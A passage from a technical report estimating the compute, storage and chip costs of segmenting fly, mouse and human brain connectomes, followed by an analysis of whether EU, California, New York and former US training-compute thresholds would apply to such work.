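If the three networks resembled the one that Wu and colleagues timed in *Chunkflow*, a thousand T4s would have needed just under five days for each network, or two weeks for all three, at a cost of about $120,000. The limit from the CPU, 2.4 million FLOP per voxel, would put the total for the three networks at no more than 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, just above the predicted 2.3 × 10²¹. A hundred H100s at 50% utilisation would do the predicted amount of work in about 13 hours.

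The hardware used for agglomeration is directly documented. The software had to group 135 billion fragments with 1.5 trillion contacts between them. It started from about 10 million small chunks and combined them through 12 levels, which took two weeks on up to 3,000 machines rented from Google. The software could process the smallest chunks in any order, but it could process each larger chunk only after finishing the eight inside it.

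Converting these machines' running time into FLOP is misleading, because agglomeration consists mostly of sorting, comparing and looking things up in memory. Each machine in the pilot had 32 virtual cores and a peak of about 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If the larger job used 3,000 of the same machines throughout, they could have performed 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than the prediction for all the neural networks. Sorting 1.5 trillion contacts takes about 40 comparisons each, or 6 × 10¹³ in all. Even a hundred times that number would be about a millionth of what the machines could have done.

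The CPU work could still have cost more than the neural networks. Running 3,000 machines for two weeks takes about a million machine-hours, which would cost $1.3 million at the $1.325 an hour that Schubert and colleagues paid for similar machines. The real cost was probably well below this, since 3,000 was the maximum number of machines and interruptible machines are cheaper.

Machine time may also grow faster than the volume. The larger job had about 1,000 times as many fragments as the pilot but took up to 5,000 times as many machine-hours, if both used their maximum number of machines throughout. This is possibly because large neurons stay frozen until the chunks are big enough to contain them, which leaves more work for the later rounds, when fewer machines can share it.

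### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

H01, a fragment of human cortex about the same size as the mouse block, contains roughly 57,000 cells (Shapson-Coe et al., 2024). According to *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*, the two projects prepared and sliced their tissue in similar ways and imaged it at similar resolutions, but used different kinds of electron microscope and very different reconstruction software. Google segmented the human tissue with FFNs, so comparing the two projects gives a good idea of how much the choice of method matters at this scale.

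The images of the human tissue take up 1.4 petabytes. At one byte per voxel, this is 1.4 × 10¹⁵ voxels, which would fill 0.7 to 0.9 mm³ if each is 4 nm across and 30 to 40 nm deep. The coarse-to-fine schedule from the 2019 fly paper used about 4 × 10⁷ FLOP per voxel imaged, which gives 5 × 10²² FLOP for the human tissue. The 2020 revision for the fly could have involved at most a complete run at full resolution. Adding such a run for the human tissue raises the total to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

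Without any coarse-to-fine saving, the full FFN pipeline would take 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP on images reduced to 8 nm and 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP at the original resolution. Google is unlikely to have used this much, since it already had a method that needed less computing and had worked for the fly reconstruction.

Google used thousands of TPUs here as well. At 10% utilisation, 2,000 of the boards assumed for the fly would perform 5 × 10²² FLOP in about two and a half weeks and 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in about six and a half weeks. These are reasonable times for such a project, but the total could still be much larger or smaller.

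### Predicted and reported computing

| Project | Tissue, mm³ | Voxel size imaged, nm | Voxel size segmented, nm | Voxels imaged | Voxels segmented | Method | Predicted FLOP | Evidence from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, Google 2019 | 0.026 | 4 × 4 × 40 | 16 × 16 × 40, then 8 × 8 × 40 | 4 × 10¹³ | 1.15 × 10¹³, including repeats | FFN | 1.5 × 10²¹ | Thousands of TPUs, time not given |
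| Fly brain, FlyWire | 0.026 | 4 × 4 × 40 | 8 × 8 × 40 (assumed) | 4 × 10¹³ | 10¹³ | Affinities | 3 × 10¹⁹ | Prediction only |
| Mouse cortex, MICrONS | 0.93 | 4 × 4 × 40 | 8 × 8 × 40 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | Affinities and two other networks | 2.3 × 10²¹ | At most 2.6 × 10²¹, from the speed of a similar network |
| Human cortex, H01 | 0.7 to 0.9 | About 4 × 4 × 30–40 | Coarse to fine (assumed) | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | Depends on schedule | FFN | 5 × 10²² to 1.4 × 10²³ | Thousands of TPUs |

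The two cubic-millimetre projects differ in computing by a factor of 20 to 60, although the methods differ by a factor of 100 or more per voxel. The gap between the projects is smaller because coarse-to-fine processing reduces the computing the FFN needs, and the mouse project ran three networks instead of one.

Dividing each project's compute by its volume of tissue makes projects of different sizes easier to compare. Google's 2019 segmentation of the fly comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP per cubic millimetre, the same as the estimate for an FFN at 10 nm with a fivefold coarse-to-fine saving. The mouse project comes to 1.2 × 10²¹ for affinities alone and 2.5 × 10²¹ for all three networks. The estimate for affinities at 10 nm was 3 × 10²¹, but the mouse project's voxels were two and a half times as large by volume.

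Masks reduced the computing a lot for the fly and probably much less for the mouse. The box around the fly brain contains 236 trillion voxels, of which only 40 trillion are tissue, so processing the whole box would have taken almost six times as much computing. The mouse block, which ran from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter, included some empty resin at the surface but was probably mostly tissue. The MICrONS team used a mask for badly aligned regions, but applied it to the networks' output, which improves the segmentation without necessarily saving computing.

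These predictions are each for one complete reconstruction, but laboratories often make several. Before publishing their 2019 segmentation of the fly, Li and colleagues made a preliminary version, which people used to trace neurons in several parts of the brain. A revision followed in 2020. Each new version could reuse some of the earlier work, but if all three had started from scratch, the project would have used about three times as much computing as a single reconstruction.

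## Estimates for a whole mouse brain and a whole human brain

Segmenting a whole mouse brain at 10 nm would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with affinities and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the full FFN pipeline. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP with affinities and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with FFNs. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, computing for the mouse brain would cost $2.5 million with affinities and $250 million with FFNs, and computing for the human brain would cost $6 billion and $600 billion. Other groups' projections for running FFNs on a mouse brain are within about a factor of four of the FFN estimate above.

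### Petabytes, exabytes and zettabytes

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) puts the volume of the mouse brain at about 500 mm³ and that of the human brain at about 1.2 million mm³. With voxels 10 nm on a side, the mouse brain comes to 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels and the human brain to 1.2 × 10²¹. Microscope images usually take one byte per voxel, so images of the whole mouse brain would take half an exabyte (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes) and images of the whole human brain 1.2 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes).

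Published figures are similar. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Brain Connectivity Workshop Series* (2021), a record of five workshops on mapping mammalian brains, gives about an exabyte for the mouse and roughly a zettabyte for the human. The human figure is comparable to all the digital data stored worldwide in 2020. The mouse figure is higher than half an exabyte because microscopes often record finer detail than the segmentation uses. At the 4 × 4 × 40 nm resolution of the MICrONS images, a mouse brain would fill 0.8 exabytes.

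Voxels 100 nm on a side would shrink a human brain scan to about one exabyte, but software could not follow the thinnest axons, which are only half as wide as such a voxel. With 18 nm voxels, which Collins and colleagues assume are small enough for tracing neurons, the scan would still take 206 exabytes.

Compression is the other way to reach exabytes. Collins and colleagues cite an algorithm that shrank electron-microscope images up to 128-fold without making the later segmentation significantly worse. Compressing a 10 nm human scan 100-fold would leave 12 exabytes. But the software would have to decompress each block before segmenting it, so the network would still process all 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. Compression would reduce the computing only if someone trained a network to work directly on the compressed data.

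Hard disks cost about $11 per terabyte in 2023. At that price, the disks would cost $5.5 million for a mouse brain at 10 nm and $13 billion for a human brain. Compressing the data 100-fold would reduce the cost for the human brain to $130 million. Cloud storage costs far more than the disks alone because it includes servers, electricity and backups. Payne's figure for storing a mouse brain's raw images was over $1 billion.

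### Computing for each brain, voxel size and method

Michał Januszewski of Google told an NIH BRAIN Initiative workshop that voxels smaller than 8 to 10 nm do not improve segmentation. He found images at 30 to 40 nm useful, but said that neurons' branches become hard to make out with larger voxels. A practical project would therefore probably use voxels of 10 to 20 nm for most of the tissue. The table includes 100 nm to show how much computing a scan would need if it did not have to resolve thin axons. Each estimate is the number of voxels multiplied by 3 × 10⁸ FLOP for the full FFN pipeline or 3 × 10⁶ FLOP for affinities.

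| Brain | Voxel size | Voxels | FFN, FLOP | Affinities, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, 500 mm³ | 10 nm | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| | 20 nm | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| | 100 nm | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Human, 1.2 million mm³ | 10 nm | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| | 20 nm | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 4.5 × 10²⁸ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| | 100 nm | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

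For a given brain, the choice of method matters most, because it changes the total a hundredfold. Voxel size matters next most, since increasing it from 10 to 20 nm divides the total by eight, and increasing it from 10 to 40 nm would divide it by 64. At 10 nm, coarse-to-fine processing could reduce the FFN figures about fivefold, to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the mouse and 7 × 10²⁸ for the human. The affinity method needs somewhere between 10⁶ and 10⁷ FLOP per voxel, so its total for the mouse is between 5 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

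If the calculation starts from the mouse brain's volume, brain size is a minor source of error. Scaling up from the fly brain is riskier, because published size ratios differ widely. Payne describes the mouse brain as about 6,500 times as large as the fly's, while Collins and colleagues calculate a ratio of 28,571.

The table covers only segmentation. Synapse detection and the other analysis steps could double or triple the affinity totals, and proofreading with a large general-purpose AI model could add 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a mouse.

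The 2026 forum post on whole-brain emulation, which underestimates the compute per voxel by a factor of about 3,000, gives 10²⁴ FLOP for segmenting a human brain with affinities at 10 nm. The table gives 3.6 × 10²⁷ for the same job, and 10²⁴ FLOP would not quite be enough for a mouse brain. The post put the cost of the chips at $5 million or less, which would be small next to the cost of the microscopes. With the corrected figure, the chips would cost about $6 billion, a substantial part of the budget even for a project of this size.

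### Other estimates for the mouse

Sheridan and colleagues projected that an FFN would take 226 years on 1,000 GPUs, an estimate that probably relies on Google's own measurements. At 10¹³ FLOP/s per GPU, this corresponds to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the figure in the table. Most of the difference disappears if they assumed voxels of 9 × 9 × 20 nm, for which the table's method gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The projected time is out of date, since a thousand H100s at 50% utilisation would do the same computation in four and a half years.

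Argonne National Laboratory, where Dong and colleagues trained their FFN, has been the source of several estimates that seem to contradict one another:

| Date | Machine | Time for a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | An existing system, not named | Tens of years |
| Early 2021 | Aurora, not yet built | Years |
| September 2021 | "Current supercomputers", not named | 1,000,000 days |
| September 2021 | Aurora, not yet built | 1,000 days |
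| August 2024 | Aurora | About 3,000 days |

Thomas Uram, an Argonne computer scientist, gave the first two estimates at the NIH workshops. Nicola Ferrier, who leads the project, gave the next two in Argonne National Laboratory's *Preparing for exascale*, which insideHPC republished as *Preparing for Exascale* (2021). Uram gave the last in an interview for AIwire's *Argonne Is Using AI to Map the Brain's Connections* (2024).

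The estimates for existing machines conflict most, ranging from tens of years to a million days (about 2,700 years). Argonne's main supercomputer at the time was probably Theta, which had a peak of 11.69 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s according to UChicago Medicine's *Neuroscientist leads unprecedented research to map billions of brain cells*. Argonne National Laboratory describes Aurora as capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 86 times as many. If both machines were equally efficient, a job that took Aurora 1,000 days would take Theta about 235 years. Tens of years therefore looks too short and a million days too long, although Theta could have needed a million days if its utilisation was as low as in the largest training runs there.

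The Aurora estimates are more useful. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 1,000 days of computing comes to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 3,000 days to 2.6 × 10²⁶. Ferrier and Uram both treat a mouse brain as a cubic centimetre, or 1,000 mm³. For a brain of 500 mm³, their figures halve to 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 1.5 × 10²⁶ in the table.

The 2024 estimate deserves more weight because it follows actual runs on Aurora. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Virtually reconstructing brains with exascale computing*, the team used up to 1,024 of the machine's nodes, about a tenth of the total, to segment a teravoxel with an FFN, and projected from this that the full machine could segment a petavoxel in a few days. Uram's 3,000 days is about a thousand times that, so the estimate assumes that the teravoxel run can grow a millionfold without losing efficiency.

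Converting Uram's mouse estimate from days into FLOP adds another uncertainty. Aurora's peak at the 16-bit precision common in AI is much higher than the nominal 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but programs rarely come close to peak. These errors push the result in opposite directions, so its close agreement with the table may be partly luck. Uram also put a human brain at 3 million days, or 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This is also close to the table, but it is the mouse figure multiplied by 1,000, so it adds no separate evidence.

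A third estimate, in dollars, is based on *Scaling up connectomics*, a report by the British research charity Wellcome on how to produce a mouse connectome. Payne adapted its costs for electron microscopy: $300 million for imaging over five years, $400 million a year for two years of aligning and segmenting the images, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Spending the whole $800 million for alignment and segmentation on H100s at $3 an hour and 50% utilisation would buy 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times what the full FFN pipeline requires.

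This is best read as an upper limit, because the $800 million presumably also pays for work on CPUs. It supports the FFN estimate more than the affinities estimate. Payne expects efficient methods, such as affinities with local shape descriptors, to cut the cost of segmentation by a factor of 10 to 100, to between $8 million and $80 million.

None of these estimates tests the affinity figure directly, but it can be compared with the compute a similar network used. Julia Buhmann told the NIH workshops that her group had searched the 50 trillion voxels of the fly brain for synapses in three days, using a U-Net on 80 GPUs. If each GPU had a peak of 10¹³ FLOP/s and ran at a third of that speed, the search took 1.4 million FLOP per voxel. This is close to the 1.7 million estimated for a single U-Net with generous overlap between blocks. Running Buhmann's network over a mouse brain at 10 nm would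 take 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about half as much as affinity-based segmentation with two networks would take.

### Chips and money

An H100 at 50% utilisation performs about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP in a year, and renting one for a year at $3 an hour costs $26,000. The following figures are for 10 nm voxels.

| Brain and method | H100-years | Cost of chips | H100s needed to finish in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
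| Mouse, affinities | 95 | $2.5 million | 19 |
| Mouse, FFN with coarse-to-fine saving | 1,900 | $50 million | 380 |
| Mouse, full FFN pipeline | 9,500 | $250 million | 1,900 |
| Human, affinities | 230,000 | $6 billion | 46,000 |
| Human, FFN with coarse-to-fine saving | 4.6 million | $120 billion | 900,000 |
| Human, full FFN pipeline | 23 million | $600 billion | 4.6 million |

A large university could afford the chips to reconstruct a mouse brain using affinities. A human brain would need 2,400 times as many chip-years. Even with the method that needs less computing, that would be a project for a government or a very large company. If the programs achieved only 10% utilisation, all the figures in the table would be five times higher.

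For affinity-based segmentation, CPU work could cost much more than GPU work. At the prices that Schubert and colleagues paid, extracting synapses and classifying cells would cost about $370 million for a mouse brain. Agglomeration could add as much as $700 million if it cost the same per cubic millimetre as the upper estimate for the MICrONS volume. At the same rates, these steps would cost up to $2.6 trillion for a human brain. Nobody would pay this, so a human project would depend on far more efficient software for these steps. The existing programs were written for volumes of a cubic millimetre or less, so there was less reason to optimise them.

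Waiting would also lower the cost. Januszewski told the workshops that the cost of computing falls about tenfold every five years. If this continued, segmenting a human brain with affinities would cost $600 million in five years and $60 million in ten. Storage gets cheaper more slowly, so future projects will be able to afford more computing for each byte they keep.

This may explain why people who use the same kind of network disagree about whether computing is an obstacle. Ferrier said in 2021 that mapping a mouse brain would need an exascale machine or a larger one. Januszewski thought existing methods could reconstruct a mouse brain at considerable cost, and that the cost would fall before the images were ready. Coarse-to-fine processing, which reduced the computing for Google's fly reconstruction about tenfold, could shorten the 3,000 days on Aurora to about 300, unless Argonne's projection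 already includes it.

The faster a project's microscopes produce images, the more GPUs it needs to segment them as they arrive. Collins and colleagues calculate that $100 million would buy 200 electron microscopes of a fast new type, which could together image a mouse brain in 0.69 years. Keeping up with them would take about 140 H100s with affinities or 14,000 with the full FFN pipeline.

A single microscope of this type would need 333,333 years to image a human brain. Finishing in ten years would take about 33,000 microscopes, at a cost of $17 billion. Processing the images in the same ten years would take 23,000 H100s with affinities or 2.3 million with the full FFN pipeline. The GPUs would cost a little over a third as much as the microscopes with affinities, and about 35 times as much with the full FFN pipeline.

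### Progress towards a whole mouse brain

No whole mouse connectome exists yet. *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (Januszewski, 2023) describes a five-year project, now under way, to map 10 to 15 mm³, or 2 to 3% of the brain. This volume includes part of the hippocampus and its surroundings, a region important for memory. The project has a budget of $33 million and should produce 25 petabytes of images. Harvard University leads it, and Google contributes computing but receives none of the public funding. At 10 nm, the full FFN pipeline would need between 3 × 10²⁴ and 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this volume, or 190 to 290 H100-years. That is two to three times as much as affinities would need for the entire brain.

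The hippocampus project is one of 11 in BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme of the US National Institutes of Health. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, leads a BRAIN CONNECTS centre that is developing methods for the whole mouse brain. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a publicly funded project with a similar aim.

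Wellcome recommends aiming for a whole mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years. It estimates that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with present technology, a third of the figure Rieger and colleagues started from. In December 2024, Payne predicted that expansion microscopy with protein barcodes could produce a mouse connectome in five years, for about a hundredth of the cost of electron microscopy. He suggests that mapping further mouse brains could eventually cost as little as $10 million each. At that price, the $2.5 million for running affinity networks at 10 nm would be a quarter of the budget, so there would be a strong incentive to use larger voxels or cheaper networks.

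### Expansion and X-ray microscopy

Expansion microscopy could reduce the number of voxels somewhat. Collins and colleagues consider expanding tissue 24-fold and imaging it with a light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer at a time. They aim for voxels of 18 nm or less in the original tissue. At 18 nm, a mouse brain has 8.6 × 10¹⁶ voxels, about a sixth as many as at 10 nm. Computing affinities would take 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP for a mouse brain and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a human brain. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long, so people would have to cut it up to image it, and any tissue lost at the cuts would interrupt the tracing.

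Payne and colleagues' barcode images have voxels of 35 × 35 × 80 nm. At that size, a mouse brain would contain only 5 × 10¹⁵ voxels. Segmentation at 3 million FLOP per voxel would take 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, or about one H100-year. The extra values recorded for each voxel add computation only in the network's first layer. The total would be this low only if the barcodes made up for the detail lost at this resolution throughout the brain.

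X-ray microscopes can image a block of tissue without slicing it. One group has imaged a whole mouse brain this way in hours, but at a resolution of 1.4 micrometres, which is far too coarse for most axons. A finer technique reached 87 nm, enough to trace the relatively thick motor axons of a fly. At the NIH workshops, Miller, an X-ray specialist, estimated the realistic limit for stained brain tissue at about 20 nm. Recording that detail generally takes voxels about 10 nm wide, so a mouse brain would still have about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels and segmenting it would need no less computing than before.

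Miller expected X-rays to complement electron microscopes rather than replace them. Workshop participants also suggested imaging a whole brain quickly at lower resolution, then returning to the ambiguous places with a finer microscope. If a network processed a whole mouse brain at 40 nm and a tenth of it again at 10 nm, it would process 8 × 10¹⁵ voxels in the first pass and 5 × 10¹⁶ in the second, together about 12% of the voxels in a full 10 nm scan. Predicting affinities for these voxels would take about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The saving would be smaller if thin axons made more than a tenth of the tissue ambiguous. The first microscope would also have to leave the tissue intact for the second.

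## Do legal thresholds on training compute apply?

No training-compute threshold in EU, California or New York law covers a network that only segments brain tissue. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and the two state laws use 10²⁶, while training a segmentation network takes about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. These laws also apply only to models that can do many different tasks, so they would not cover a segmentation network even if its training exceeded the threshold. Inference does not count toward the thresholds, although running the full FFN pipeline over a mouse brain would take more operations than Anthropic used to train most of the models it released in 2026. The laws can apply to general-purpose models that a laboratory might use for proofreading, but the duties fall mainly on the companies that trained them.

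### The rules side by side

Whether a rule covers a project depends on the rule's compute threshold, which operations count towards it, what kind of model the rule applies to, and who has to comply. The last row of the table describes a US order that is no longer in force.

| Rule | Number | Operations counted | Kind of model | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, as an indicator | Training, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | Can do a wide range of tasks | Providers that place the model on the EU market | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
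| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | The same | General-purpose models only | The same | Also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The original training run and later modifications | Broad training data, general output, many tasks | Developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish information about models, report safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
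| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California | Developers, in two tiers | Similar to California's |
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | Training | Powerful models with possible military or other dangerous uses | Companies developing them | Report to the federal government |

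### The European Union

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. If training such a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. The provider can try to rebut the presumption.

The Act sets no compute threshold for counting a model as general-purpose, but the Commission added one in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The trade publication PPC Land reports that this is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters, or weights,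 on a large dataset. The Commission's experts looked at eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

A model can pass this test and still fall outside the definition. The law firm Freshfields gives two of the Commission's examples, models that only transcribe speech and models that only increase the resolution of images. Segmentation closely resembles increasing resolution, because in both cases a network turns an image into another grid of numbers and can do nothing else. Segmentation is even less general, because its output, a set of affinities or a map of one neuron, is of little use outside microscopy.

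Conversely, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can count as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. A laboratory therefore has to consider what its model can do as well as how much compute it used for training.

An earlier draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. That is about what Meta used to train Segment Anything, and it is the upper estimate for the largest version of TokenUnify, the network pretrained on unlabelled brain images. Under the draft, a model's ability to generate text or images also counted, so both models would probably have stayed outside the presumption. But the final threshold lets large microscopy models use ten times as much compute before they reach it.

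Two other limits on the Act's scope help a connectome project. The rules for general-purpose models apply only to providers that place a model on the EU market, and a laboratory does not do this when it runs its own network on its own images. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. This exemption is less certain if the laboratory releases its model to the public, because other people may use it for something else.

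Legislators amended the Act in 2026, postponing the deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems because the necessary technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The high-risk rules depend on how people use a system, for instance as a safety component of a product, so they could cover a network trained with any amount of compute. A medical device that used brain segmentation to guide surgery might qualify as high-risk, but mapping a dead mouse's brain for research would not.

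The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier models". According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model must be trained on a broad data set using more than 10²⁶ operations, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The operation count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications.

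A segmentation network meets none of these conditions. It is trained on one kind of image, usually from a few pieces of tissue, and produces one kind of output. If it is adapted to another species, its task is still to trace neurons.

The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues over $500 million, which must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Google and Harvard University, which leads the mouse hippocampus project, both have revenues far above that threshold, so the revenue test would not exempt them. The duties still don't apply to their segmentation work because of what the networks do and how little compute it takes to train them.

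New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that passed the 10²⁶ threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned its definition of covered models with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also changed the definition of large developers from one based on compute to one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

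The old cost test would have made no difference to a connectome project. At $3 an hour for an H100, all of a project's training runs would cost about $5,000, even at the upper estimate of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Running the full FFN pipeline over a mouse brain would cost about $250 million, but that cost is for inference, not training.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models that requires transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that California's law inspired the Illinois law.

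### The former US threshold for biological data

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The lower threshold was set because a model trained on genes or proteins might help someone design a pathogen or a toxin, even if its training took far less compute than a large language model's. That threshold shows that a government can set a stricter limit for one field of biology, and a future rule could do the same for brain data.

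The wording of the 2023 order would not have covered connectomics. A biological sequence is the order of the units in a molecule, such as the bases in DNA or the amino acids in a protein. An electron-microscope image records brightness at each point in a slice of tissue, and a series of slices is not a biological sequence. Protein barcodes are not sequence data either, because the microscope records which proteins a neuron contains, not the order of their amino acids. But some groups tag neurons with random strands of RNA and read them with a sequencing machine, and a model trained mainly on those readings might have met the definition.

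A rule that applied the same 10²³ threshold to brain images would still have allowed ordinary segmentation work. It would have affected only a laboratory that wanted to pretrain an unusually large model.

The order also required companies to report large computing clusters. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre with very fast connections between machines, or about 100,000 H100s. Segmenting a human brain in five years would take 46,000 H100s with affinities and 900,000 with FFNs and coarse-to-fine processing. But segmentation does not need fast connections, so even the larger project could have divided its chips among several sites, each below the threshold.

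### Training a segmentation network

A laboratory that trains a U-Net or an FFN to trace neurons has no duties under any of these thresholds, because the network performs only one task and takes too little compute to train.

Large pretrained models of microscope images are harder to classify. Scientists often call them foundation models, which is also a legal term in the state laws. EM-DINO, pretrained on 5 million electron-microscope images, is meant for many tasks, such as finding mitochondria and outlining cells. A regulator could argue about whether these tasks are distinct enough to make it general-purpose. But all of them involve analysing microscope images, and a model of this kind can't write text, answer questions or generate a picture from a description. EM-DINO's training compute is also below the thresholds in the state laws.

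DINOv3, Meta's model for everyday photographs, comes closer to being covered in Europe because its largest version took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train. It converts images into lists of numbers that other networks can use for many purposes, but it does not generate language, images or video. If the Commission decided that it was general-purpose, Meta would be the provider, and a laboratory that trained a small network on DINOv3's output would not take on Meta's duties.

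### Running a network over a whole mouse brain

Segmenting a mouse brain with the full FFN pipeline takes about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 15 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 1.5 times the threshold in California and New York. This compute does not count toward either threshold, because both cover only the compute used to train a model, and segmentation runs a trained network without changing its weights.

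Training and inference are harder to separate for language models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and a program scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make good ones more likely. Most of the computing can go into generating the attempts, which is the same operation as inference. This computing counts under the California law because it is part of training.

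A project could in principle keep training its network as it worked through a brain, for example by fine-tuning it each week on parts of the segmentation that people had corrected. This would count toward the training compute, but even frequent fine-tuning on small corrected regions would leave the total far below 10²⁵ operations.

### Training one network on another's segmentations

When a laboratory trains a network on segmentations made by another network, the computing used to make those segmentations may count as training compute for the new network, even though it is inference for the network that made them.

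European law comes closest to counting the compute used for connectome reconstruction. A recital to the AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes its articles, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards a model's cumulative training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes generating synthetic data that the developer later discards, but not generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

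At 3 × 10⁸ FLOP per voxel, the full FFN pipeline uses 10²⁵ FLOP to segment about 33 mm³ of brain at 10 nm, which is two to three times the volume of the hippocampus project. If all of this counted as training compute, a small network trained on the resulting labels with 10¹⁹ FLOP would have a legal total a million times higher than the compute used to train it. Segmenting with affinities takes less compute, so a laboratory would have to segment more than 3,000 mm³, or over six whole mouse brains, to reach the same total.

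Most of this computation would probably not count. The recital concerns activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities, and a laboratory segments a brain to study it. Someone who later trains a network on the result is reusing scientific data. A segmentation also may not be synthetic data, since the images are real and only the labels come from a network. Many laboratories publish their segmentations, which would then fall under the exclusion for public data. The case for counting the computation is strongest when a laboratory segments tissue only to produce labels and keeps them private.

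Whether the compute used for machine labelling counts towards the training total has no legal effect for a segmentation network, because the 10²⁵ presumption applies only to general-purpose models. It could matter to a company that used vast amounts of machine-labelled brain data to train a model that also handled text and other images. The company would have to decide how much of the labelling compute to count, and that could determine whether the model crossed the threshold.

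California's definition mentions the original training run and later modifications of the model but not the making of training data, so on a plain reading the computing used to make the labels would not count. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. It would not have covered a segmentation network trained on another's outputs, because neither would have been a frontier model.

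### Fine-tuning a general-purpose model for proofreading

A language model that a laboratory adapts to find split and merge errors begins as a general-purpose model. Training a model with 12 billion weights takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the Commission's indicator, but fine-tuning it takes at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The laboratory becomes a provider itself only if it changes the model significantly. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 12-billion-weight model, that would be more than 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The fine-tuning uses about 1/25,000 of the original compute.

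Developers often don't publish their training compute, so the guidelines set substitute thresholds. If the original model poses a systemic risk, the laboratory compares its own compute with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². Even this lower threshold is about 800 times the compute needed to fine-tune the proofreading model.

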